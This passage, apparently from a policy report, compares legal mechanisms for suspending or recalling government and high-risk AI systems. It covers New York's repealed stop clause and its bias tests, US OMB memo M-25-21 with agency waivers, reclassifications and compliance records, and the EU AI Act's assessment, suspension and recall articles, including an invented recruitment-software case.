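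One common test is the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978 as a rule of thumb for hiring. Under this rule, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate. Here the ratio is 72 divided by 80, or 0.90, so the software passes.

Another approach is to ask whether chance could explain the gap. The usual calculation divides the gap by its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would typically vary by chance if the software treated both groups alike. With an overall approval rate of 78.4 percent, the standard error is:

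√(0.784 × 0.216 × (1/8,000 + 1/2,000)) = 0.0103

The gap is 0.08, which is 7.8 times the standard error. Statisticians usually call a gap significant if it is more than about 1.96 times the standard error, so this one is far too large to be due to chance. If the assessor had checked only 250 applications, with 160 of 200 approved in group A and 36 of 50 in group B, the approval rates would be the same, but the gap would be only 1.2 times the standard error, which is not significant.

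| Test | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule, applied to approvals | 72 ÷ 80 = 0.90 | Passes |
| Four-fifths rule, applied to refusals | 20 ÷ 28 = 0.71 | Fails |
| Significance test, 10,000 applications | 0.08 ÷ 0.0103 = 7.8 | Significant |
| Significance test, 250 applications | 0.08 ÷ 0.0651 = 1.2 | Not significant |

The second row uses the same decisions as the first but counts refusals, comparing group A's rate of 20 percent with group B's 28 percent. Under Section 503, an agency that wanted to keep its software could have reported the ratio for approvals or tested a small sample, and one that wanted to end a troublesome contract could have reported the ratio for refusals or tested a large sample.

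Neither a significance test nor the four-fifths rule is adequate alone for a large public system. Consider a system with 800,000 applicants in group A, 80 percent of whom are approved, and 200,000 in group B. An approval rate of 79.75 percent for group B would already differ significantly in the statistical sense, although only 500 more people would be refused than at group A's rate. Group B could still pass the four-fifths rule with an approval rate of 64 percent, which would mean 32,000 more refusals than at group A's rate.

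Neither test measures whether the decisions were right, either. If 80 percent of group A and 72 percent of group B qualified, and the software approved exactly those people, it would have made no mistakes. Some people would still call the outcome biased, perhaps because the eligibility rules disadvantage group B. Others would say that the agency should change the rules and keep the software. Amsterdam and Britain both found bias in their welfare fraud models but made opposite decisions about using them.

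A legislature could settle much of this by specifying the outcome to compare, the minimum sample size and how large a gap counts as bias. Any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but setting these rules in advance would make it harder for an agency to choose the test after seeing the data.

### Who could have enforced it

Section 503 set no penalty and named no regulator. Agencies had to publish their assessments, so a journalist or campaigner might have found an admission of bias and asked why the tool was still running. But an agency could redact parts of an assessment if the tool included technology for detecting fraud, provided it explained how it reached that decision. Many of the benefit-screening tools most likely to harm people would have qualified for this exception.

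An affected person could perhaps have gone to court. New York judges can order officials to carry out a duty that leaves them no choice, and "shall cease" imposes such a duty. The case would have been fairly strong if the assessment said the tool was biased, but much weaker if the agency had tested badly and found no bias, because the duty to stop depended on the finding and not on the bias itself.

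The state attorney general, Letitia James, created a unit in November 2026 to enforce state AI laws and investigate possible harms, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The unit can't enforce the clause because it was repealed. If the clause had survived, the attorney general would have been in an awkward position, since the same office normally defends state agencies when people sue them.

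### The dispute over the law

Unions supported the legislation. NYSUT (2025), the state teachers' union, wrote in its memo that governments were already using AI to decide eligibility for benefits and process records, often without oversight or the knowledge of the people affected. The Public Employees Federation (2025), a union of 54,000 professional and technical state workers, urged Hochul to sign the 2025 bill and noted that it now covered local governments and schools. In a New York State Assembly press release on the earlier bill, Mario Cilento, president of the state's AFL-CIO union federation, accepted AI as an "efficiency tool" but did not want it to replace jobs or human judgment.

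These arguments support scrutiny and job protection more than an automatic stop. The better argument for the stop is that the law already forbids public bodies to discriminate, so an agency that knows its software discriminates has little excuse to keep using it. That argument holds for a clear finding of unlawful discrimination, but is less convincing for a small statistical gap that the agency could correct in a week.

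The Empire Center, an Albany think tank that favours lower public spending, thought the LOADinG Act favoured public employee unions at the expense of efficient government. It accused the unions of trying to "avoid if not effectively ban" technology that could do state employees' work. The criticism was partly justified for the original act, which barred agencies from giving software future duties that employees would ordinarily perform, as well as existing ones. The February 2025 amendment dropped the restriction on future duties and kept the protection for existing ones.

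The stop clause didn't directly protect jobs, but it raised a similar worry about efficiency. An agency might hesitate to buy software that it could lose overnight because of a disputed finding, or might have to keep enough staff to do the work by hand. The job protections that the Empire Center disliked would have partly addressed this worry by making a stop easier to carry out. An agency that can't dismiss its caseworkers when it installs a new tool still has people who know how to process claims if the tool has to stop.

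Those protections survived both rounds of amendment, but the assessments and the stop clause did not. The 2026 act spells out the protections for employees of local governments, school districts and public universities. That the protections outlasted the assessments somewhat supports the Empire Center's view of whose interests the law served, although it may only reflect what Hochul would accept. The text of the repeal includes no reason.

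## The US federal government: comply by a deadline or stop

New York repealed its stop clause before any agency had to obey it, but a similar US federal rule reached its deadline. Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put a set of safeguards in place for their most consequential AI systems or stop using them. A few systems went out of use around that date. Others stayed in use without all the safeguards, either because agencies decided the rule did not cover them or because nobody made the agencies stop.

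The rule comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' budgets and management. OMB issued the first version, memorandum M-24-10, in March 2024 under President Biden. From December 2024, agencies had to apply minimum practices to AI that affected people's rights or safety, and stop using any system they could not make compliant, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy. On 3 April 2025, President Trump's budget director replaced that memo with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which kept the basic design and gave agencies 365 days to comply.

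The newer memo, M-25-21, is looser in some respects. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) finds that it dropped the duty to give the public plain-language notice of a system and the right of some affected people to opt out. It also no longer expressly requires agencies to measure whether a system performs worse for some demographic groups (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*, 2026). An agency must still describe how it would deal with unlawful discrimination, but it might not have looked for evidence of it.

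M-25-21 applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for an official decision or action that has legal force or otherwise significantly affects rights or safety. The memo lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including face recognition by law enforcement, fraud detection in government services and the screening of job applicants. It covers AI already in use, whereas Canada's directive exempts most systems from before April 2020. The memo does not cover national security systems, and the intelligence agencies do not have to follow its minimum practices.

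These seven practices require an agency to test the system before deployment, complete an AI impact assessment, monitor the system in use, train the people who operate it, provide suitable human oversight, offer affected people a review or appeal, and take feedback from users and the public. The memo qualifies several of them with phrases such as "where appropriate". The assessment must cover the system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews it, and an official then signs to accept the risk. An agency that buys its AI and can't inspect the code may test the system from outside or send test data to the supplier.

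### Two reasons to stop

The 365-day deadline concerned whether an agency had carried out the practices, regardless of how well the AI worked. If the agency had not done so for a particular high-impact use, it had to "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality", though it could keep the rest of the software running. Even an accurate and fair system had to stop if it lacked an appeals process. A system with a strongly negative assessment met the assessment requirement as long as the agency had written the assessment, had it reviewed and had an official accept the risk.

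A separate duty does depend on the result. If an agency cannot properly mitigate the risk, it "must cease the use of the AI". This requirement is in the memo's general guidance, not in the detailed instructions that follow. It sets no deadline or risk threshold and does not assign the decision to anyone. The sentence before it requires agencies to have a plan for suspending high-impact AI if it performs badly and keeping it suspended until they have restored compliance.

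Suppose a federal benefits agency finds that its fraud-screening tool wrongly flags disabled claimants twice as often as others. Under New York's repealed clause, a finding of bias would have ended the tool's use. Under M-25-21, the agency meets the first duty by recording the gap and completing the other practices. The second applies only if the agency concludes that it can't reduce the risk enough, and the agency could argue that having caseworkers check every flag would do that. The people making that judgment may also want to keep the tool.

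The deadline has an advantage over a rule like New York's. If an agency loses a system only for skipping the assessment, it has no reason to hide a bad result. Checking whether an assessment exists is also easier than checking whether a risk is tolerable.

### How waivers work

An agency's chief AI officer, in coordination with other relevant officials, can waive one or more of the practices for a particular system, but may not delegate the decision. The officer must first determine in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system in its setting, that following the practice would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

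The chief AI officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, along with its scope, justification and supporting evidence. The agency must also publish a summary of the waiver and the reasons for it, as far as law and government policy allow. An agency with no waivers must state that publicly, unless it has reclassified systems to report. The chief AI officer must certify every year that each waiver is still valid, and must reassess it if circumstances change significantly.

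OMB receives the report, but the waiver does not need its approval. The chief AI officer, who is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency, can renew the waiver indefinitely. In Canada, a department that wants an exception must send its request to an outside board. Some US agencies have added their own check. Langevin notes that the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, sends waiver requests to a board of senior officials as well as to its chief AI officer.

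Pilots limited in scale and duration need no waiver, because the memo exempts them from the minimum practices. The chief AI officer must certify each pilot, people should be able to opt out where possible, and the agency should still follow the practices where practicable.

### What agencies had done by April 2026

Shortly after the deadline, FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done and checked their published inventories of AI uses. The table gives the main results from its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

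| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
| Labor | One high-impact use, which removes personal information from records; said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| NASA | One high-impact use, with monitoring unfinished and no completed independent review |
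| State | Retired one high-impact use that had been a pilot; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not meet every requirement |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| General Services Administration | Had ended no uses for non-compliance; its inventory did not sort uses by risk |
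| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Identified no high-impact uses |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | No updated inventory and no reply |

Veterans Affairs provides the best evidence that the deadline had an effect. It had far more high-impact uses than the other agencies that replied, including software that helps doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It completed nine compliance fields for each use, though these show only that the department reported doing the work. It also retired or moved back four systems, which then no longer had to meet the requirements. The department did not explain why it chose those four. They may have failed a test, lacked paperwork or been of little use.

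Some agencies' replies were more reassuring than their inventories. A NASA spokesperson said its one high-impact system had the proper guardrails, but the inventory showed that two were incomplete. The Environmental Protection Agency said it was still confirming the status of its systems and would take any corrective action needed. Read strictly, the memo required both agencies to waive the missing practices or stop using the AI.

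Later evidence from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) suggests that agencies did not necessarily stop using a system when they missed the deadline. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined the records for five AI uses and found no testing documents for four of them, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). IRS managers said they had checked the data but had not made it a priority to document or standardise the checks. The IRS agreed to complete impact assessments by November 2026 for the high-impact AI it was already using. The memo's deadline for completing such assessments or discontinuing the systems was seven months earlier.

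### Reclassification

An agency can avoid the requirements by deciding that a system is not high-impact. If the use is on the list of 15 categories, an official has to explain the decision in writing to the chief AI officer, who can overrule it at any time. The agency must publish a summary of the decision and its justification, as it must for a waiver. But the official only has to show that the AI's output is not a principal basis for a significant decision or action, not that the safeguards would do harm.

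Some reclassifications are easy to defend. The two uses the Energy Department reclassified were Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and a general office assistant will rarely be a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. The department did not respond when FedScoop asked about the change.

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets personnel policy for the federal civil service, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, even though hiring is one of the 15 categories. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), OPM argues that an official who independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the AI's work supplies "the decision's own justification". Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, wrote that "overly cautious" agencies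 had been treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a technology policy nonprofit, welcomed the clearer guidance but objected to this part. He argued that software that summarises candidates and recommends some of them will probably have a large influence on who gets the job, and that agencies could now use it without the minimum practices. He added that a high-impact label doesn't ban a tool, a point OPM also makes in its memo.

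OPM's reasoning works for applications that an official reads. If software scores 1,000 applications and a recruiter reads the top 50, the recruiter can give independent reasons for choosing among those 50, but the score alone explains why nobody read the other 950. The reasoning also assumes that agencies have enough staff for a real review. An Agriculture Department technology official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts, according to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026).

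The Department of Homeland Security often used similar reasoning. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that the department's January 2026 inventory had 51 active high-impact uses and 46 more that it had presumed to be high-impact but determined were not. One of the 46 is ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to find addresses in records such as warrants. The department says that ELITE produces only addresses and that officers check each lead before deciding what to do. Varoon Mathur, a former AI adviser at OMB, called the classification "jarring to see".

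Another example is a surveillance tower that watches the border and alerts agents if it detects what is probably a person. Homeland Security argues that the AI "merely alerts to the presence of an item". Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, replies that the alerts determine where the department sends armed agents, who can't watch the whole border themselves. Froude, an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, adds that people cannot disregard an AI's output once they have seen it.

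The memo gives each side some support. Under one footnote, AI can be part of a high-impact process without being a principal basis for the decision. But the memo also allows a high-impact finding "whether there is or is not human oversight", so having a human reviewer doesn't settle the question. The phrase "a principal basis", rather than "the principal basis", suggests that a decision can rest on both the AI's output and an officer's judgment. On that reading, Froude has the better argument about the tower, since being stopped by armed agents can significantly affect a person's rights. The department's case is stronger for a tool that only retrieves an address, provided officers actually check it.

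Homeland Security's next inventory, posted in July 2026, contained further downgrades. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) reclassified an identity app for travellers without giving a reason and removed the details it had previously published about the safeguards. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology called this perhaps "the most troubling entry in the set". The department justified downgrading a database of visa applicants by describing it as an advanced search function. It also moved one airport screening tool up to high-impact.

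An agency can reach the same result by never classifying a system as high-impact. The Small Business Administration, which had reported no high-impact uses in April, was running a pilot, missing from its inventory, to detect fraud in pandemic loans. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency's inspector general considered the pilot high-impact and managers disagreed. Fraud detection in government services is on OMB's list, so the managers at least had to explain their view in writing. The agency later accepted the inspector general's recommendation to set up a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

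### Waivers and returns to pilot status

Waivers were much rarer. In April, FedScoop found that most agencies did not mention them and that the Energy Department was one of the few using them. Its waiver excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, although the department classed the tool as not high-impact and so didn't need a waiver.

The likely reason agencies reclassify systems instead of issuing waivers is that a waiver takes more work and attracts more attention. The chief AI officer has to defend it to OMB within a month and again every year, and the public can see from the published waiver that a high-impact system lacks a safeguard. A reclassified system needs no annual renewal, and officially it isn't missing any required safeguard. If the safeguards are impractical, a waiver is better for the public because it keeps the remaining practices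 in force and puts a named official's reasons on record.

Homeland Security has since given its own chief AI officer broader power. Its revised Directive 139-08, which took effect in September 2026, lets the officer waive any of its requirements, including the list of prohibited uses. Bowman told FedScoop that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule" (*What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, 2026). He objected that the officer can grant waivers without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, and that the waivers have no expiry date.

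A waiver under the directive must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, including M-25-21, so the officer should still need one of OMB's two grounds to excuse a high-impact system from an impact assessment. The waiver clause matters more for prohibitions that exist only in the directive, such as its ban on using AI for improper large-scale tracking of people. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubts that the consistency requirement will restrain anyone, because a competent officer could write a justification that explains away any conflict.

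The question may soon matter in practice, because in September ICE awarded a $125 million contract for services that would let it monitor a million people. An ICE spokesperson said the agency would assess whether any use of AI under the contract was consistent with the directive. Neither the spokesperson nor the critics cited a case in which the officer had used the new power.

ICE avoided the requirements for another system by changing its status. It had listed a tool that captures and analyses licence plates as operational since September 2025. According to FedScoop, the July inventory listed the tool as a pilot again, without explanation, and ICE had removed the entries on its safeguards, all previously marked "in-progress". Actually returning the tool to a small trial would be a sensible response to unfinished safeguards, but if ICE changed only the label, the tool kept reading drivers'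 plates without those protections.

### Silence and Mobile Fortify

Publishing nothing was the simplest course, and at first it had no visible consequences. Homeland Security had some excuse, since a partial government shutdown had limited its work for more than 50 days by the April survey. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that the shutdown did not excuse missing a deadline everyone knew was coming. Anex-Ries pointed out that agencies had been working on much the same practices since March 2024.

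Agencies had to document their practices and be ready to report them to OMB by the deadline, so a department that had published nothing by then could still have complied. Outsiders could not tell whether it had, and they had little power to find out. The memo sets no penalty and expressly creates no rights for the public, so it would be hard to enforce in court. OMB can demand an agency's records, and inspectors general can investigate and make recommendations, as they did at the IRS and the Small Business Administration.

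One example of a system in daily use is Mobile Fortify, a phone app that immigration agents use to photograph a person's face and compare it with government records. According to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026), the databases behind it hold more than 1.2 billion face images, and agents have used the app on protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants. DHS says in its *AI Use Case Inventory* that it uses the app because agents in the field have little information and otherwise have to search several separate systems to identify someone.

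ICE began using the app on 20 May 2025, about seven weeks after OMB issued M-25-21. The memo requires an impact assessment "before deploying any high-impact AI use case", and Homeland Security classed the app as high-impact. FedScoop reported, citing the inventory, that ICE was still working on the assessment in January 2026, after eight months of use. ICE also had no fail-safe, no appeals process and no finished plan for monitoring harm. It could perhaps have argued that the 365-day period covered new systems as well as old ones, but under that reading the words "before deploying" would have had little effect during that year.

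The app was still in use in April, and the department published nothing more about its safeguards until July. FedScoop quotes Anex-Ries as saying that people should have "pretty big questions" about what happened in between. According to EconoTimes, the new inventory described ICE's monitoring as sufficient but included no results or error rate. ICE also said that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which CBP operates.

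The same inventory shows that Homeland Security has retired some systems. ICE stopped using the Hurricane Score, which since 2019 had rated how likely people with pending immigration cases were to abscond, on a scale of one to five. It also retired a high-impact tool for screening job applicants that it had introduced only in January. The department gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether the safeguards influenced either decision.

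Critics and official auditors have reached different conclusions about the inventory partly because they asked different questions. In February the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the January version contained the required information, but it did not examine whether the systems worked. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that the department has not met even the current administration's minimal standards of transparency. EconoTimes reports that an earlier audit by the department's inspector general found 66 AI uses left out of the public inventory without formal justification, which supports part of their complaint.

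Mobile Fortify also raised a dispute under privacy law, which requires a separate privacy impact assessment for many federal systems. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, objected in a coalition letter that ICE had not done one specifically for the app, even though the agency's preliminary review had found that it needed one. In June 2026 a Homeland Security document revealed plans to issue the technology to local police, according to *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026). Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement* reports that ICE's privacy office decided its existing paperwork was "sufficient currently" and would cover the local version for three years unless the use of personal data changed. Lawmakers investigating Mobile Fortify maintain that it needs its own assessment.

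## The EU AI Act: assessment without a veto, and separate powers to recall

US agencies mostly decide for themselves whether a high-impact system may stay in use. The EU's AI Act gives regulators more say. They can order a company to take a harmful system off the market and have it switched off at every organisation that bought it. The Act also requires some organisations to write an impact assessment, but a bad result does not automatically stop them using the system. The powers to stop a system are in other articles, which set their own conditions.

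The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bans a few uses of AI and applies most of its other duties to high-risk AI systems. Some of these are part of products that EU safety rules already cover, such as medical devices. Others serve sensitive purposes that the Act lists, including recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Most duties for systems with the listed purposes start on 2 December 2027.

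### An assessment that nobody has to approve

Article 27 requires certain deployers to write a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system for a listed purpose. According to the copy of *Article 27* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site run by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, the duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, banks that score people's credit, and insurers that use AI to price life or health cover. Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as water supply, are exempt. So are most private employers, such as a supermarket chain that uses AI to filter job applications.

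The deployer describes how it will use the system, for how long and how often, and which groups of people the system is likely to affect. It lists the specific risks to those people, how humans will oversee the system, and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. *Recital 96* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), part of the Act's explanatory preamble, suggests involving affected groups and independent experts, but deployers don't have to. Deployers may reuse parts of a data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law often requires for the same system.

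The duty to assess applies to the first use of a system, according to Springlex (2024), an online edition of the Act. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or on one the provider wrote about its own product. If the deployer considers that something has changed, it must update the information.

The deployer then uses an official template, which is still a draft, to send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products on sale. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission, the EU's executive, is taking comments on the draft until 15 January 2027. Public authorities must also enter a summary of their findings in an EU database, most of which is public, but a bank only has to notify the regulator.

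Article 27 sets no score or threshold that would rule a system out. The regulator does not have to approve the assessment or even reply, and there is no waiting period. A hospital could notify the regulator that its new recruitment software will probably disadvantage older nurses, and start using it the next day without breaching Article 27. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), published by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, criticises the article for its limited scope and "minimal procedural safeguards". The penalties are also weaker than for other duties, because the Act's main list of fines covers deployers that break Article 26 but omits Article 27. The penalty for skipping an assessment therefore mostly depends on national law.

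### Who can stop a system

The hospital might still have to stop, because a bad assessment can set off duties under other articles.

| Article | Who acts | Trigger | What must happen | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | Deployer | Reason to think that normal use may present a risk | Suspend use, and tell the provider and the regulator | Without undue delay |
| 20 | Provider | Reason to think that the system breaks the Act | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall it | Immediately |
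| 79 | National regulator | The system presents a risk and turns out to break the Act | Order correction, withdrawal or recall | At most 15 working days to comply |
| 82 | National regulator | The system follows the Act but still presents a risk | Order measures that remove the risk | Set by the regulator |
| 93 | European Commission | Breach of the rules for general-purpose models, or a serious concern about them | Request correction, restriction, withdrawal or recall | None fixed |

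Article 26 comes closest to making an unfavourable assessment binding. If the hospital has written that its software is likely to discriminate, it can hardly deny that it has "reason to consider" that the software presents a risk. But the Act takes its definition of risk from general product law, under which the possible harm must go beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. The hospital makes that judgment first, and it may have no other way to sort applications. If it ignores the duty, it could face a fine of up to €15 million, though each country decides to what extent it fines its own public bodies. Article 26 does not specify when the hospital may start using the software again.

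The provider's duty under Article 20 depends on whether the system breaks the Act, not on how much harm it does. The words "as appropriate" let the provider choose between repairing the system and pulling it. That choice is reasonable for a small fault, but a company with many customers will nearly always prefer a repair.

Articles 79 and 82 involve an outside body, the regulator, as the Tellico Dam case involved the Interior Department. If the regulator has good reason to think that a system presents a risk, it must evaluate the system against all the Act's requirements. ENNHRI (2025), a network of Europe's national human rights institutions, points out that the regulator must also inform and cooperate with national rights bodies, such as equality commissions, if it finds a risk to fundamental rights. If the regulator's staff read it, a hospital's notification under Article 27 could give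 them reason to evaluate a system.

Under Article 82, compliance is no defence for a system that still does harm. The US deadline left such cases largely to the agencies' own judgment. Article 82 does not mention withdrawal or recall by name, however, and the provider could argue that a lesser measure would remove the risk.

The Act also leaves less room for the reclassifications that US agencies used. A provider may declare that a system for a listed purpose is not high-risk, for example because it only does a narrow preparatory task. The provider must write down its reasons, register the system, and show regulators the reasons if they ask. But such a system is always high-risk if it profiles people. A program that scores job applicants therefore stays high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final choice.

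### Withdrawal and recall

The Act uses "withdrawal" more narrowly than ordinary speech, where withdrawing a system means ending it for good. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the definitions of withdrawal and recall. A withdrawal is "any measure aiming to prevent an AI system in the supply chain" from "being made available on the market". A recall is a measure aimed at getting back a system that deployers already have, or at "taking out of service or disabling the use" of it.

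Suppose 40 employers use a recruitment program when the regulator orders its withdrawal. The provider can't sell it to a 41st, but the 40 may keep using it to rank applicants. To protect the people a system already affects, a regulator has to order a recall or persuade each deployer to suspend use.

A recall is easier when the program runs on the provider's own servers, because the provider can switch it off for everyone within hours. If each employer has installed a copy, the provider needs their cooperation. With cloud software, a withdrawal might gradually have the same effect as a recall, because renewing a subscription might count as a new supply and employers would then lose access as their contracts ran out. Neither measure has to be permanent, since the provider could fix the program and offer it again.

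### A recruitment program from complaint to recall

In an invented example, a company starts selling a program that scores job applicants in January 2028, using a model it has trained for that purpose. Its 40 customers are a public hospital and 39 private firms. Only the hospital had to write an assessment, in which it rated the risk of discrimination as low and named someone to handle complaints.

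In February 2029 a nurse complains that she never gets an interview. The hospital checks 600 qualified applicants, half of whom had taken a career break to care for children. The program shortlisted 40 percent of those without a break (120 of 300) but only 20 percent of those with one (60 of 300). Most of those who took a break are women, so the hospital suspects unlawful sex discrimination.

A breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights counts as a "serious incident", which providers must report to national authorities. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) describes this duty. The dates below assume no public holidays.

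| Date | What happens | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March 2029 | The hospital finishes its check, suspends use, and tells the company and the regulator | Without undue delay |
| 20 March | The company reports a serious incident | At most 15 days after learning of it |
| 27 March | The regulator has the company warn its other customers, and starts an evaluation | Appropriate measures within 7 days of the report |
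| 1 June | The regulator finds that the company never checked its training data for this bias, and invites it to respond | No deadline for the evaluation; at least 10 working days to respond |
| 18 June | The regulator orders a withdrawal and a recall | Without undue delay |
| 9 July | The company must have complied | At most 15 working days |

The recall takes 18 weeks from the hospital's discovery, and the evaluation takes up most of that time. The regulator could have moved faster in March if it had judged the risk serious and seen no other way to remove it. The 15-working-day limit, which Springlex reproduces from Article 79, starts only once the regulator has made its finding and issued the order, which could take a slow or understaffed regulator a year.

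Before the warning in March, the 39 private firms may not know that anything is wrong. The warning gives them reason to think that the program presents a risk, so each of them must suspend it too. If they all do, the program is out of use more than three months before the recall takes effect.

If the company ignores the order, the regulator can itself ban and recall the program, but only in its own country. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within three months, the other member states must accept the measure as justified and take similar action. If somebody does object, the Commission has six months from the notification to decide whether the measure is justified. A company that notified customers in only one country could therefore keep selling elsewhere for a while, although its duty to correct the program applies across the EU.

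The nurse gains little from these rules. She can complain to the regulator and ask the hospital to explain the program's role in its decision, but a recall does not reopen her application. She would have to rely on equality law to have it reopened or to get compensation.

The Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which is a model that can do many different tasks, such as a large language model. If the recruitment company had trained such a model, the national regulator would have had to ask the AI Office to act, and the office could have taken four months to say whether it would. The office can order a recall, or close the case by making the company's promises binding. The detailed rules for these proceedings were still in draft when the Future of Life Institute published its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing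 Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) in November.

### Later dates, and an exemption for existing systems

The duties for listed purposes were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a package to simplify its digital rules. The regulation delayed the start to 2 December 2027 for listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. These new dates also apply to the duties in Articles 20, 26 and 27.

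The European Parliament and Council gave practical reasons. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so were many national authorities. The Commission had wanted the duties to start only after it confirmed that the standards were ready. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

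The dates matter because Article 111(2) exempts a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the start date, unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, not just the copies already sold, so a company that lawfully sells one copy of a recruitment program on 1 December 2027 can sell the same design to a new employer in 2032 without meeting the high-risk requirements. By postponing the start date, the 2026 regulation gave companies 16 more months to bring such systems to market.

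It is unclear how far the exemption goes. Read literally, Article 111(2) exempts the operators of an unchanged older system from everything in the Act except its bans. A deployer would then have no duty under the Act to suspend the system, and a regulator could not use Article 79 to recall it. The preamble to the 2026 regulation refers more narrowly to additional requirements and certification. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's summary, also describes an exemption from the high-risk requirements. A court may eventually have to decide between these readings. Data protection and equality law apply to older systems under either one.

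Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. The 2024 Act already set that date, so for the listed purposes the delay shortened their extra time from four years to two years and eight months. If the recruitment program in the example had gone on sale in November 2027, the hospital could have used it without an assessment until August 2030, and the private firms could have done so indefinitely. It is less certain whether the 2030 deadline applies to private companies that provide public services, because Article 27 names such companies but the deadline refers only to public authorities.

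### Legal certainty or a reward for neglect

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, said that the delay and Article 111 together create "a loophole", according to agentliability-eu.pages.dev, a website on AI liability. For example, if two companies have sold similar biased recruitment programs since 2026 and one redesigns its program in 2028 to remove the bias, that company must then meet every high-risk requirement, while the company that changes nothing stays exempt. Canada's exemption for older systems creates the same incentive to leave them unchanged.

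The incentive is weaker if ordinary repairs don't count as significant changes. The preamble to the 2024 Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification". This is a change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose, and that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. An exempt system never had this assessment, so nobody can look up which changes its provider had planned. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to leave a biased model alone, even if a court would treat the repair as minor.

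Defenders of the exemption can point out that a company building a system in 2025 had no finished standards to follow. It may not have kept the training and testing records the Act requires, and it can't always recreate them. If the requirements applied to old systems immediately, missing records alone might force customers to drop products that work well. With a clear cut-off date, buyers also know which rules a product has to meet.

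These are good reasons for a transition period, but they don't explain why it should never end for private users. Elsewhere the Act provides certainty by setting a deadline, which is 2030 for public authorities and August 2027 for providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025. The exemption is also generous by the usual standards of EU product law, which requires each new unit to meet the rules in force when the maker first supplies it. Someone who buys an old design in 2032 has not relied on the earlier rules.

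How much harm the exemption does will depend on how often systems change. Recruitment tools built on large language models will probably change enough within a year or two to lose the exemption. The critics have the better argument about systems like a bank's credit-scoring formula, which might stay the same for a decade and affect millions of people in that time.

### General-purpose models and enforcement so far

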